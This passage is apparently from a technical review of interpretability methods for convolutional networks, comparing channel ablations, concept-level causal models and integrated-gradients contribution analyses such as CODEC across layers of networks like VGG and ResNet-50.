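To measure a channel's effect, researchers record the network's accuracy on a set of test images. They then overwrite the channel's activations at every position with a fixed value, run the same images again and note the change in accuracy. They restore the channel before testing the next one.

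*Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) describes a slower version in which researchers remove a component and then retrain the network. Without retraining, the drop in accuracy measures how much this particular network relies on the channel. The drop that remains after retraining measures how well a network can do without the channel, so it may be small even if the original network relied on the channel heavily.

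Some researchers set a filter's weights and bias to zero instead of its activations. The result is the same if a ReLU directly follows the convolution. But many networks have batch normalisation in between, which rescales each channel using its average and spread over the training images, then adds a learned constant. In these networks, a channel with zero weights and bias outputs a constant that may be above zero, unless the experimenter also switches off the normalisation.

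The effect of removing an activation also depends on the value that replaces it. Suppose a later unit computes 2a + b, and the activation a is 5 for every image. Setting a to zero lowers the result by 10, but setting it to its mean changes nothing. Since a never varies, it carries no information about the image, and only the mean ablation shows this.

However, replacing a channel's activations with their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more channels, zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean. A plausible explanation is that ReLU makes zero a common activation. A channel that outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth has a mean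 of 1, a value it never takes.

### Activations that no image could produce

Either replacement can put a layer into a state that no image could produce. If two first-layer channels without biases have the edge filters (1, −1) and (2, −2), the second activation is always twice the first, so an edge might give 3 and 6. Zeroing the first channel gives 0 and 6, a pair that no image could produce. Real channels are rarely exact multiples of each other, but they overlap, so their activations are still related in many ways.

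Comparing the size of the image with the size of each layer gives an idea of how tight these ties are. A colour image for VGG-16 consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, while the first layer has about 3.2 million activations. All possible images together can therefore produce only a small fraction of the layer's conceivable states, and an arbitrary change to the activations will almost always produce a state that no image can produce. Each layer in the fourth group of convolutions still has about 401,000 activations, and the number falls below that of the image only in the fifth group, to about 100,000. This argument is rough, since natural photographs produce only a small part of the possible states at any depth, but it suggests that unnatural activations may distort results more in some layers than in others.

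Harradon and colleagues warn that breaking the correlations between activations can produce misleading output. A drop in accuracy after an ablation shows that the intervention had an effect, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses the feature on ordinary images.

Weakening a channel instead of removing it can show whether the findings depend on complete removal. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) scaled down the weights leading out of a unit or channel to between about 1% and about 50% of their original strength, over 1,000 runs. Largely the same units and channels came out as important at every setting, so these findings do not depend on complete removal. But they used a statistical test of whether an effect differs from zero. With enough images, even a tiny effect will pass, so the test is a poor guide to which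 layers matter most.

### Removing one channel at a time

Morcos and colleagues compared layers by zeroing single units or channels in three networks. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The others were an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In all three, these ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. This contradicts any general claim that early features have no effect.

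Layer width may explain part of the difference. The CIFAR-10 network had 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last, so an early channel made up 1.6% of its layer and a late one only 0.2%. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because the digit network showed the same pattern even though its two hidden layers were equally wide.

The main subject of the experiment was class selectivity, which measures how strongly a channel favours one class. If μ_max is the channel's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all other classes, then

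selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A channel that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity rose with depth in both CNNs, but the damage from ablation did not rise with selectivity. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relationship in the late layers. A late channel that looked like a detector for one class was therefore no more important to the network's overall performance than a channel that responded to many classes.

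Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can hide large effects on single classes. They removed a channel that responds to beds from the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. In the three convolutional layers they plotted, removing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. In the fifth layer, more than half of the channels lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, and the largest drop was 50 points.

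The largest of 365 losses will be large partly by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the channels, removed one of the resulting directions and rotated the layer back. The largest losses from removing random directions were smaller than those from removing real channels. This control also helps with the problem of unnatural activations, because removing a random direction disturbs the layer too.

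Small groups of channels had much larger effects. For each class, the researchers removed channels one after another, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The researchers could also partly predict which class would lose the most accuracy when they removed a given channel. A simple classifier that used the channel's match with labelled visual concepts picked the correct class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases.

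Researchers still dispute how closely a unit's selectivity correlates with the damage that removing it does to performance on single classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a significant but weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant.

Depth and architecture alone do not determine how much a single channel matters, because training also affects it. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in the fifth convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of that layer's channels at each training step. Removing one channel from that layer afterwards did much less damage to any class, but removing one from the fourth layer did more. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes networks more robust to the removal of many channels.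 Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster as channels were removed than networks trained on correct labels.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating single units can show only whether selectivity affects a trained network, not whether networks need to learn it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this need by penalising selectivity during training. They found that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later.

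### Removing groups of filters

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed the same proportion of filters from each layer, which avoids the problem of unequal widths. They used a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, trained on ImageNet, and removed 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the filters in one of its 16 convolutional layers. They built a group around each filter in turn by adding the filters with the most similar weights. Removing similar filters together makes it less likely that a close substitute remains.

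The loss of accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with depth, and was largest at the layers numbered 33 and 46. The numbering evidently includes the steps between convolutions. If it starts from zero and counts every convolution, normalisation, ReLU and pooling step, these layers are the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutions. On the same count, the last convolution had a comparatively small effect. When the proportion removed rose from 10% to 25%, the losses at the 3rd, 6th and 7th convolutions grew considerably, while the loss at the 13th hardly changed.

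The pattern also varied between classes. Removing 10% of filters harmed one class more than others at the 3rd and 7th convolutions but less at the 11th. Meyes and colleagues had expected early layers to matter most, because their features are useful for many classes. They suggest that other filters duplicate the early features but not those of the two critical layers. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it. They also removed filters by zeroing the weights and biases, so unless they switched off the normalisation too, some removed channels may have kept a constant activation above zero.

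A small fully connected network for handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, showed redundancy directly. Removing one of these units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. For one pair of units, as in the two-out-of-three problem, the network still classified more than half of the sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified those same sixes when both were removed.

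The researchers then froze the layers of VGG-19 before the damage and retrained the rest. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five highest scores. With a quarter of the filters removed at the 11th or 15th convolution, one epoch of training brought this accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% of the filters removed, retraining brought it back to within four points. The surviving filters must have carried most of the information the task required. Much of the initial loss probably arose because the later layers could not yet use the altered activations, so a drop in accuracy may not reflect an equivalent loss of information.

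Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a much larger effect when they chose filters for a particular class. Their CIFAR-10 network has 32 filters in the first convolutional layer, 64 in the second and 128 in the third. For each class, they picked the eight filters most strongly associated with it and set their activations to zero after the ReLU. They tested the network on images of that class that it had originally classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. (The paper reports 100 images per class in the text but 1,000 in a table.) Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, to 61.7%, compared with a drop of only 3.6 points when they removed eight random filters.

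The gap between chosen and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. It was in the same direction for all ten classes but much smaller for deer, at 4.7 points. Multiplying the activations of eight filters associated with a different class by 30, 50 or 70 changed the answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Activations that large are far outside the normal range, but the random control shows that amplification alone rarely has this effect.

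The candidates came from all three convolutional layers, and the headline figures combine them. The figures therefore show that a few well-chosen filters can matter a great deal, but not at which depth. Eight filters drawn at random from all 224 would include, on average, about one from the first layer, two from the second and five from the third. If selectivity rises with depth here, as it did for Morcos and colleagues, the chosen filters come mostly from the third layer. Part of the gap between the effects of removing chosen and random filters could then be due to a difference between layers, so random filters drawn from the same layers as the chosen ones would make a better control.

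### Ablating a statistical model instead

Narendra and colleagues wanted to predict the effect of an ablation without carrying it out in the network. They reduced each channel's grid of activations to a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared activations, and used linear regression to predict each number from all the numbers in the previous layer. To include the effects of interventions in the data, they zeroed a random 10% of the filters in a layer and recorded what happened in later layers. Setting a channel's number to zero in the fitted regression model estimates how much accuracy the network would lose without that channel.

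The regression approach was tested on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The regression model of VGG-19 was right on 90.2% of images, close to the network's own 91%. The model of ResNet-32 was right on only 72.7%, against the network's 92.4%. For LeNet-5, a small early CNN, the model reached 83.0% although the network itself scored 70.6%, so the model was not reproducing the network's answers. Even similar accuracy is weak evidence that a model would respond to an ablation in the same way as the network.

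A sequence of linear regressions also cannot represent two channels that can each compensate for the other's removal, because it amounts to one linear formula in which the effects of separate removals on a score add up. Narendra and colleagues use the model of VGG-19 to list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine convolutional layers. In the first layer, for example, filters 15, 11 and 20 rank as most important. These rankings compare filters within a layer and do not show whether early or late layers matter more.

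### Harradon's concept images

Harradon and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to data from interventions, but removed concepts instead of channels. To extract the concepts, they inserted autoencoders at several depths of a trained network. An autoencoder has a coder, which compresses activations into a simpler code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the code. Here the code is a set of concept images, each a grid that marks where a particular pattern occurs in the picture.

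Training an autoencoder means reducing its losses, which are numbers that measure its errors. Let a be the original activations, c the coder, d the decoder and r the rest of the network after that point. The two reconstruction losses are:

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|₁

L_deep = KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))))

The shallow loss adds up the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The deep loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare the network's answer from the original activations with its answer from the rebuilt ones. The researchers gave the deep loss far more weight, so the decoder can alter the activations slightly as long as the answer stays the same. Further losses favour concept images that are mostly zero, smooth and independent of one another. The researchers balanced the losses by looking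 at the results and adjusting the weights by factors of ten.

They trained the autoencoders one at a time, starting with the shallowest, and inserted each into the network before training the next. Each coder and each decoder has three convolutional layers. The text mentions three or four autoencoders spaced evenly through the network, but the results for VGG-16 list five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

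The researchers ran many images through the network with the autoencoders in place. In each run, they set each concept image to zero with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, and recorded the resulting values further on in the network. They expected the decoder to turn the altered code into activations with realistic correlations. Since most of the code is already zero, a blank concept image is less unusual than a blank channel. But the decoder was trained only on codes from real pictures, so a code with a person's head and legs but no outline may still produce activations that no picture could. The researchers do not report testing this.

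They then built a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. They averaged each concept image over all positions and sorted the averages into two bins, low and high. Each concept depends only on the concepts one level nearer the image, and the shallowest concepts depend on the image's labels.

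The causal effect of setting concept X_i to the value x_i on an outcome x_j, such as the answer "pedestrian", is:

Effect(x_i → x_j, Z) = P(x_j | do(x_i), Z_i) − P(x_j | Z_i)

Here Z is everything observed about the image, and Z_i is the part of it that does not lie downstream of X_i. The expression do(x_i) means that someone sets the value by hand. The formula compares the intervention with no intervention at all, whereas most measures compare two interventions. The expected causal effect is the average over the possible values of the concept, weighted by their probabilities given all the evidence:

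E[Effect] = Σ P(x_i | Z) × Effect(x_i → x_j, Z)

For example, suppose the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 if a concept is set to high, 0.5 if it is set to low and 0.7 without an intervention. The two effects are +0.2 and −0.2. If the evidence makes it certain that the concept is high, the expected effect is 0.2. If the evidence gives high a probability of 0.75, the expected effect is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. If high and low are equally likely, the expected effect is zero, even though the concept affects the output. The expected effect therefore depends on what counts as evidence as well as on the network.

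### Do deeper concepts have larger effects?

Harradon and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on the Inria pedestrian-detection dataset. They list the expected causal effects of 14 concepts over the whole dataset. The largest effect at each level rises steadily with depth, from 0.017 at the shallowest level to 0.175 at the deepest. The other concepts do not follow this pattern.

| Level | Expected causal effects of the listed concepts | Median |
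|---|---|---|
| 0 (shallowest) | 0.017, 0.012, 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.028, 0.024, 0.001 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.057, 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.097, 0.0007 | 0.049 |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.175, 0.008, 0.008, 0.003 | 0.008 |

The effect of the strongest concept at each level increases with depth, but deeper concepts do not have larger effects in general. Three of the four deepest concepts have smaller effects than two of the three shallowest, and the median effect is lower at level 4 than at level 0. Across all 14 concepts, level has practically no correlation with effect rank.

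What a concept represents seems to matter at least as much as its level. The strongest concept at level 3 marks a person's outline and has an expected effect of 0.097. In one photograph its effect was 0.13, more than that of any other concept. The weakest concept, also at level 3, marks feet, and its effect is about 130 times smaller. Depth cannot explain this difference because both concepts are at the same level.

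The increase in the maxima is probably not due to chance, since five numbers in random order would form a rising sequence only once in 120 times. But it may come from the method, although this is an inference from the design, not a measured result. In a simple chain of variables with two values each, the effect of the first variable on the last is the product of the effects at each link. If setting a concept to high instead of low raises by 0.55 the probability that the next is high, the effect is 0.55 after one link, 0.30 after two and 0.05 after five. A shallow concept has more links between it and the output, so its measured effect shrinks more.

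Averaging and binning make the links weaker in the model than they are in the network. Edges arranged in the shape of a person and the same edges scattered over a wall can have the same spatial average and so fall into the same bin, although only the first arrangement would activate a later concept that detects outlines. Late concepts are probably affected less, because the mere presence of a person's outline is already quite informative about the answer.

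The numbers fit this explanation well. From the deepest level to the shallowest, each maximum is between 0.50 and 0.59 times the one before, almost the same sequence as a chain that lost a little under half of the effect at every link. This does not prove the explanation, because the Bayesian network contains many parallel paths whose effects can add up or cancel. A real increase in effect with depth could also produce such a sequence, and so could simply being closer to the output. A more direct test would zero one concept image at a time and read the pedestrian probability from the convolutional network itself, without the averages, the bins or the Bayesian network.

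The table also covers only one network and one task. Harradon and colleagues applied the method to two other networks but give no comparable table for them. Level 0 refers to the shallowest autoencoder, not the first convolutional layer. In a VGG-19 trained on bird species, a concept image from the shallowest autoencoder picked out heads, so even this level can represent more than edges and colours. The result therefore does not contradict the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing early channels does more damage. The two studies also removed different things and measured different outcomes.

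### Recent work on concept effects

Two recent methods also connect concepts to a network's output, but neither settles the question of depth. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) traces concepts through CNNs with three and five layers. It assigns each filter a score for every concept and looks for pairs of filters in neighbouring layers whose scores rise and fall together across images. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, it found a path from vertical strokes and curves through a cornered shape to the digit 7. Concepts from the higher levels of its concept list became more prominent in later layers.

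These paths are correlations, so the researchers tested them by cutting the connections between the paired filters. In the digit network, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, once they had cut nearly 30% of the connections. When they cut only connections outside the paths, accuracy was still around 60% after they removed almost 95%. In a second network, which separates carnivores from herbivores, cutting the paths reduced accuracy to as little as 40%. Mu and colleagues point out that this is worse than guessing and conclude that the cuts destroyed essential semantic structure. But the two classes make up 60% and 40% of the images, so a damaged network that always gave the rarer answer would score 40%. The researchers applied the same threshold to all layers, so the losses can't be traced to a particular depth.

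Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, offer a better solution to the problem of unnatural activations. They freeze a trained network and add a module that converts its last hidden layer into one vector per concept, followed by a new output stage. Another model learns which vectors are normal for each concept. To measure a concept's effect, they can replace its vector with a realistic one for the opposite case, such as a yellow belly on a bird that had none, and leave the other concepts unchanged. They applied the method to aircraft control, a driving game and the classification of 200 bird species.

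However, the effects belong to the added module, and training pushes those of absent concepts towards zero and makes those of present concepts add up to the output. A large effect may therefore reflect this training more than the original network. All the concepts also come from the last hidden layer, so the method as it stands cannot compare early features with late ones. Drawing realistic replacements at several depths would remove one source of distortion from such a comparison.

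## How contributions to the output change from layer to layer

An ablation measures how the output changes when a feature is removed. Attribution methods instead take the score the network computed with every feature in place and divide it among the units of a layer. A unit's contribution is its signed share, which is negative if the unit lowered the score. If the shares in every layer add up to the same total, layers are easier to compare than in the ablation studies.

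### Dividing a score among units

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used method called integrated gradients. It compares an image x with a baseline x', usually a completely black image. Imagine the black image brightening gradually until it becomes the photograph. At each stage the picture is x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 to 1. The contribution of pixel i to the score y is the total change in the pixel times the average derivative along the way:

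IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂x_i) dα

The average matters because a score can level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant. On the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1, the full change in f.

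Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that their formula reduces to

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) (dh_j/dα) dα

where h_j is the activation of unit j. As the image brightens, the activation changes. At every small step, the method multiplies this change by the derivative of the score with respect to the activation, and then adds up the products. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in three equal steps, while the derivative is 2, then 2, then 0. The contribution is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, even though small changes to the finished image's activation have no effect on the score.

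### The same total in every layer

If a layer is complete, the score depends on α only through that layer's activations. The chain rule then splits the change in the score into one term per unit:

dy/dα = Σ_j (∂y/∂h_j) (dh_j/dα)

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

Σ_j C_j = y(image) − y(baseline)

The right-hand side does not depend on the layer. If the "bicycle" logit is 2 for a black image and 12 for a photograph, the contributions add up to 10 in every complete layer, from the first to the last. This property is called completeness. The units' shares of that total change from layer to layer.

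The average share therefore depends mostly on how many units a layer has. VGG-16 has 32 times as many units in its first layer as in its last convolutional layer, so the average contribution per unit is 32 times larger in the last one. But the first layer has only an eighth as many channels, so its average contribution per channel is eight times larger. A claim that contributions grow or shrink with depth needs to specify whether they are measured per unit or per channel.

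The totals agree only if the baselines match. Some versions of the method draw a straight line between two sets of activations instead of between two images. The total stays the same if the line starts from the activations the black image produces. If it starts from all zeros in each layer, the totals can differ, because the later layers' biases turn those zeros into different scores.

Even when the total is fixed, its division is partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, assigns 1/2 to each. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that only path-based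 methods satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that their argument fails, because it relies on a cost-sharing theorem for cases where no share can be negative, and restores a version of the result by adding a requirement.

### Contributions that cancel

Large contributions can cancel and give a total of zero. Suppose three neighbouring units in a channel have activations (5, 5, 5). The next layer multiplies them by the weights (−1, 2, −1), adds the results and applies a ReLU. The contributions are −5, +10 and −5, so the sum and the output are both 0.

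| Units set to zero | Activations | Weighted sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| left | (0, 5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| centre | (5, 0, 5) | −10 | 0 |
| left and right | (0, 5, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the whole channel does not change the output, but removing one outer unit raises it to 5. Someone who tested only the whole channel might conclude that its units have no effect, when in fact their effects cancel. The filter responds to a narrow bright line, such as (0, 5, 0), but not to uniform regions, so the same channel can have no net effect in one part of an image and a strong effect in another.

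Strictly, −5, +10 and −5 are shares of the weighted sum, not of the output. As the activations rise together from zero, the sum stays at exactly 0, where a ReLU has no derivative. With a bias of 1, the sum is 1 all along the path, the derivative is 1, and the three shares are exact contributions to the output. The output is 1 with or without the channel. Removing an outer unit raises it from 1 to 6, which matches the unit's contribution of −5. Removing the central unit lowers it only from 1 to 0, although that unit's contribution is +10.

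Cancellation is also common in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, and removed its 256 filters one at a time for each of 100 sentences. For most sentences, the sum of the effects was far smaller than the sum of their absolute values, so the positive and negative effects largely cancelled.

### How contributions change through ResNet-50

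In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured contributions across the layers of a large network, ResNet-50. Their method, CODEC, first computes contributions and then looks for groups of channels that contribute together. They ran the network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and used integrated gradients to divide the top logit, the score of the predicted class, into contributions. They then added up the contributions at all positions in each channel to get one number per channel for each image.

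They approximated the integral with ten steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, and advise users to check that the contributions add up to the change in the score. Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between ten and 100 steps in a small network for handwritten digits. ResNet-50 is much deeper, so this is only weak evidence that ten steps are enough.

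Melander and colleagues first measured sparsity, the degree to which a few channels account for most of the contributions. They used the Hoyer index. For n channels with contributions c, its standard formula is

(√n − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖c‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. Four channels with contributions (1, 1, 1, 1) have an index of 0, (3, 1, 0, 0) has an index of 0.74, and (4, 0, 0, 0) has an index of 1. Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth and became sparser in later layers. Many channels are active on a given image, but fewer of them account for the score, especially late in the network.

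Since a channel can raise the top logit without favouring that class over others, Melander and colleagues also divided the difference between the top two logits into contributions from each channel. These contributions were about as sparse as before, so the finding does not depend on effects shared by the two leading classes. Similar sparsity does not show that the same channels were responsible in both cases.

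Contributions also became higher-dimensional. The researchers averaged them over the images of each class and counted how many independent patterns across channels they needed to reproduce 95% of the variation between classes. This number rose with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. Part of the rise may come from the architecture, since the first blocks of ResNet-50 output only 256 channels, which cannot vary in more than 256 independent ways, while the last blocks output 2,048. Comparing contributions with activations in the same layer avoids this problem.

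The third change is that positive and negative contributions within a channel cancel less in later layers. Melander and colleagues separated the two before summing over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This correlation weakened with depth, so late channels tended to push the score mainly in one direction. The researchers suggest that neighbouring edges and textures carry much of the same information, and that early channels remove this overlap by contributing with both signs. The (−1, 2, −1) filter works this way, but they did not test the explanation.

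The architecture guarantees part of this result too. After its last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and multiplies the average by one weight per class, so every position in a channel has the same weight for a given logit. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so a channel in the last block cannot make both positive and negative contributions unless the black image produces sizeable activations. Training may still affect how quickly the network approaches this separation of signs.

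### Groups of channels that contribute together

CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder, a variant of the tool Harradon and colleagues used to extract concepts, to find recurring patterns in the contributions. The autoencoder takes the list c of channel contributions for one image and produces a code z with three times as many entries as the layer has channels. It sets every entry of z below a threshold to zero, so only some remain active for any image. It then rebuilds the contributions as Dz, where D is a matrix of non-negative weights, and training minimises the squared error ‖c − Dz‖².

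Each column of D is a mode, a set of channels that tend to contribute together. The corresponding entry of z, the mode's loading, measures how strongly the mode is present in an image. The rebuilt contributions accounted for 85% of the variance on average. The autoencoder received only positive contributions, so the modes describe only channels that raise the top logit.

Many modes tracked classes, even though the autoencoder did not use class labels. Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings on the 50,000 images with a list that marks images of one class with 1 and all others with 0. Contribution modes correlated more strongly with classes than activation modes did, particularly in the middle layers, and more strongly than single channels did. The number of modes with a correlation above 0.2 rose with depth.

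A mode can meet the correlation threshold of 0.2 even if most of the pictures that activate it belong to other classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a mode that switched on fully for all 50 pandas and for 1,150 other pictures would still meet it. Many of these modes may therefore represent features that several classes share. Two modes in a middle layer that correlated strongly with violins responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, even in pictures of other classes.

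The modes changed little when the researchers varied the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalties, but the dictionary needed more modes than there were channels. For their main results, the researchers used a threshold of 0.9, which made rebuilding less accurate than a threshold of 0.5 did.

### Removing the channels of a mode

To test whether the modes affect the network's answers, Melander and colleagues found the mode that correlated best with each class and removed the channels with the highest weights in it. For the class "black widow", they took channels from the two best modes. Removing 2% of the channels (about 20 in a layer of 1,024) greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows.

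Across many classes, the researchers could destroy the network's ability to recognise the target class by removing fewer channels when they selected them by contributions rather than by activations. They also combined all the modes that correlated with dogs. Removing the selected channels in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little damage to other classes.

The ablations became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently at this depth, but the architecture also changes there. They number ResNet-50's 16 blocks from 0 to 15, and its stages have three, four, six and three blocks, so block 7 is the first of the third stage. There the number of output channels doubles from 512 to 1,024, and the height and width of the grid halve. The jump could come from the extra channels,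 the coarser grid, a change in the features or a combination of these. Repeating the experiment on a network whose stages start at different depths would help separate these explanations.

The results were weaker for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention rather than the local filters of a CNN. Melander and colleagues treated the patches as positions and the entries of each patch's vector as channels. Contribution modes again identified better targets for ablation than activation modes did, but the ablations were less effective than in ResNet-50. Sparsity fell in the first blocks before increasing.

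Correlation and effect also diverged in the transformer. In the vectors at the end of each block, activation modes correlated more strongly with classes than contribution modes did. Yet in the later half of the network, removing an activation mode's channels harmed performance on other classes more than on the class the mode correlated with.

Inside a transformer block, a skip connection carries information around the attention layer and the small fully connected network, so their contributions do not account for the whole score. Removing either one entirely from a single block lowered accuracy by only about 10%. Comparisons between the size of their contributions and those at the end of a block are therefore unreliable.

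Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a three-layer CNN that predicts how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. An output cell was sensitive to different visual patterns at different moments, depending on which modes were active. Similarly, in the door experiment of Bau and colleagues, a channel's effect depended on the state of the rest of the network.

### Concepts in the later layers

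In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) estimated how much human-chosen concepts, such as stripes, contribute to the output in different layers. They subtract the average activations for random images from the average activations for example images of a concept, which gives each channel a weight for how well it matches the concept. They then combine these weights with the channels' contributions, counting only the parts of the image where the concept appears.

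Across the last seven layers of several CNNs, concept contributions, averaged over 200 images per class, usually grew with depth and were highest in the last layer. Among the exceptions were golf balls, for which dimples and a spherical shape mattered more in an earlier layer. In a network that classified celebrities by gender, lipstick and beards already favoured one answer over the other in earlier layers, possibly because the task was simpler. The method can also help explain errors. When one network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, spots accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

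Completeness means that the total contribution does not grow with depth, so a growing total cannot explain the usual increase. A concept's share can rise because the network relies on it more or because later channels match the concept more closely. The comparison between layers is also weakened because De Santis and colleagues start from all-zero activations in every layer, which are not matching starting points, and then discard negative contributions and rescale the rest.

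A controlled test supports the method in the last convolutional layer. De Santis and colleagues trained networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding letter tags to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They then showed the networks pictures with the wrong tags. When accuracy fell, which meant that a network relied on the tags, the measured contribution of the objects generally fell too. They did not run this test on other layers, so it does not validate the comparison between layers.

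### How well contributions predict interventions

Melander and colleagues call a contribution "a direct causal measure", which is true in a limited sense. Each derivative is the effect of a very small intervention on an activation, and integrated gradients adds up these effects as the image brightens. But the sum need not equal the effect of removing the unit once the image is at full brightness.

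In the two-out-of-three network, a unit's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. As a, b and c rise together from 0 to 1, the output increases only while their sum is between 1 and 2, and each unit contributes 1/3. Removing any one unit has no effect, and removing two lowers the output by 1, although their contributions add up to only 2/3. Contributions give credit to features that can replace one another, which single ablations miss, but they do not show how many of these features must be removed before the output changes.

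*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a general version of this limit. None of the methods it examines, including integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. In tests on pixels with Inception V3, a large CNN, the contributions often had the wrong sign.

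Contributions still predict the effect of removing a filter much better than activations do. For each of 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten GoogLeNet filters with the largest contributions, one at a time. The drop in the top logit correlated with the contributions at 0.79. When they repeated the test with filters ranked by activation, the correlation was only 0.07. Removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the network's answer. The test covered only the top-ranked filters, so it does not show how accurate the contributions of the others are.

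Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, warn that completeness does not guarantee accuracy. They prove that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a network's behaviour. The theorem covers a broad class of models and does not establish how often this happens in trained CNNs. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly on suitable inputs, which can work better than a complex attribution method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adds that methods with similar properties approximate the input multiplied by its derivative, and may share that method's tendency to highlight edges whether or not they matter.

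Melander and colleagues changed the network, measured the result and compared the target class with others, so their ablations provide stronger causal evidence than the contributions themselves. But they ablated only selected channels, mostly in groups. They did not test the contributions of the remaining channels, although the findings on sparsity, dimensionality and sign also depend on them.

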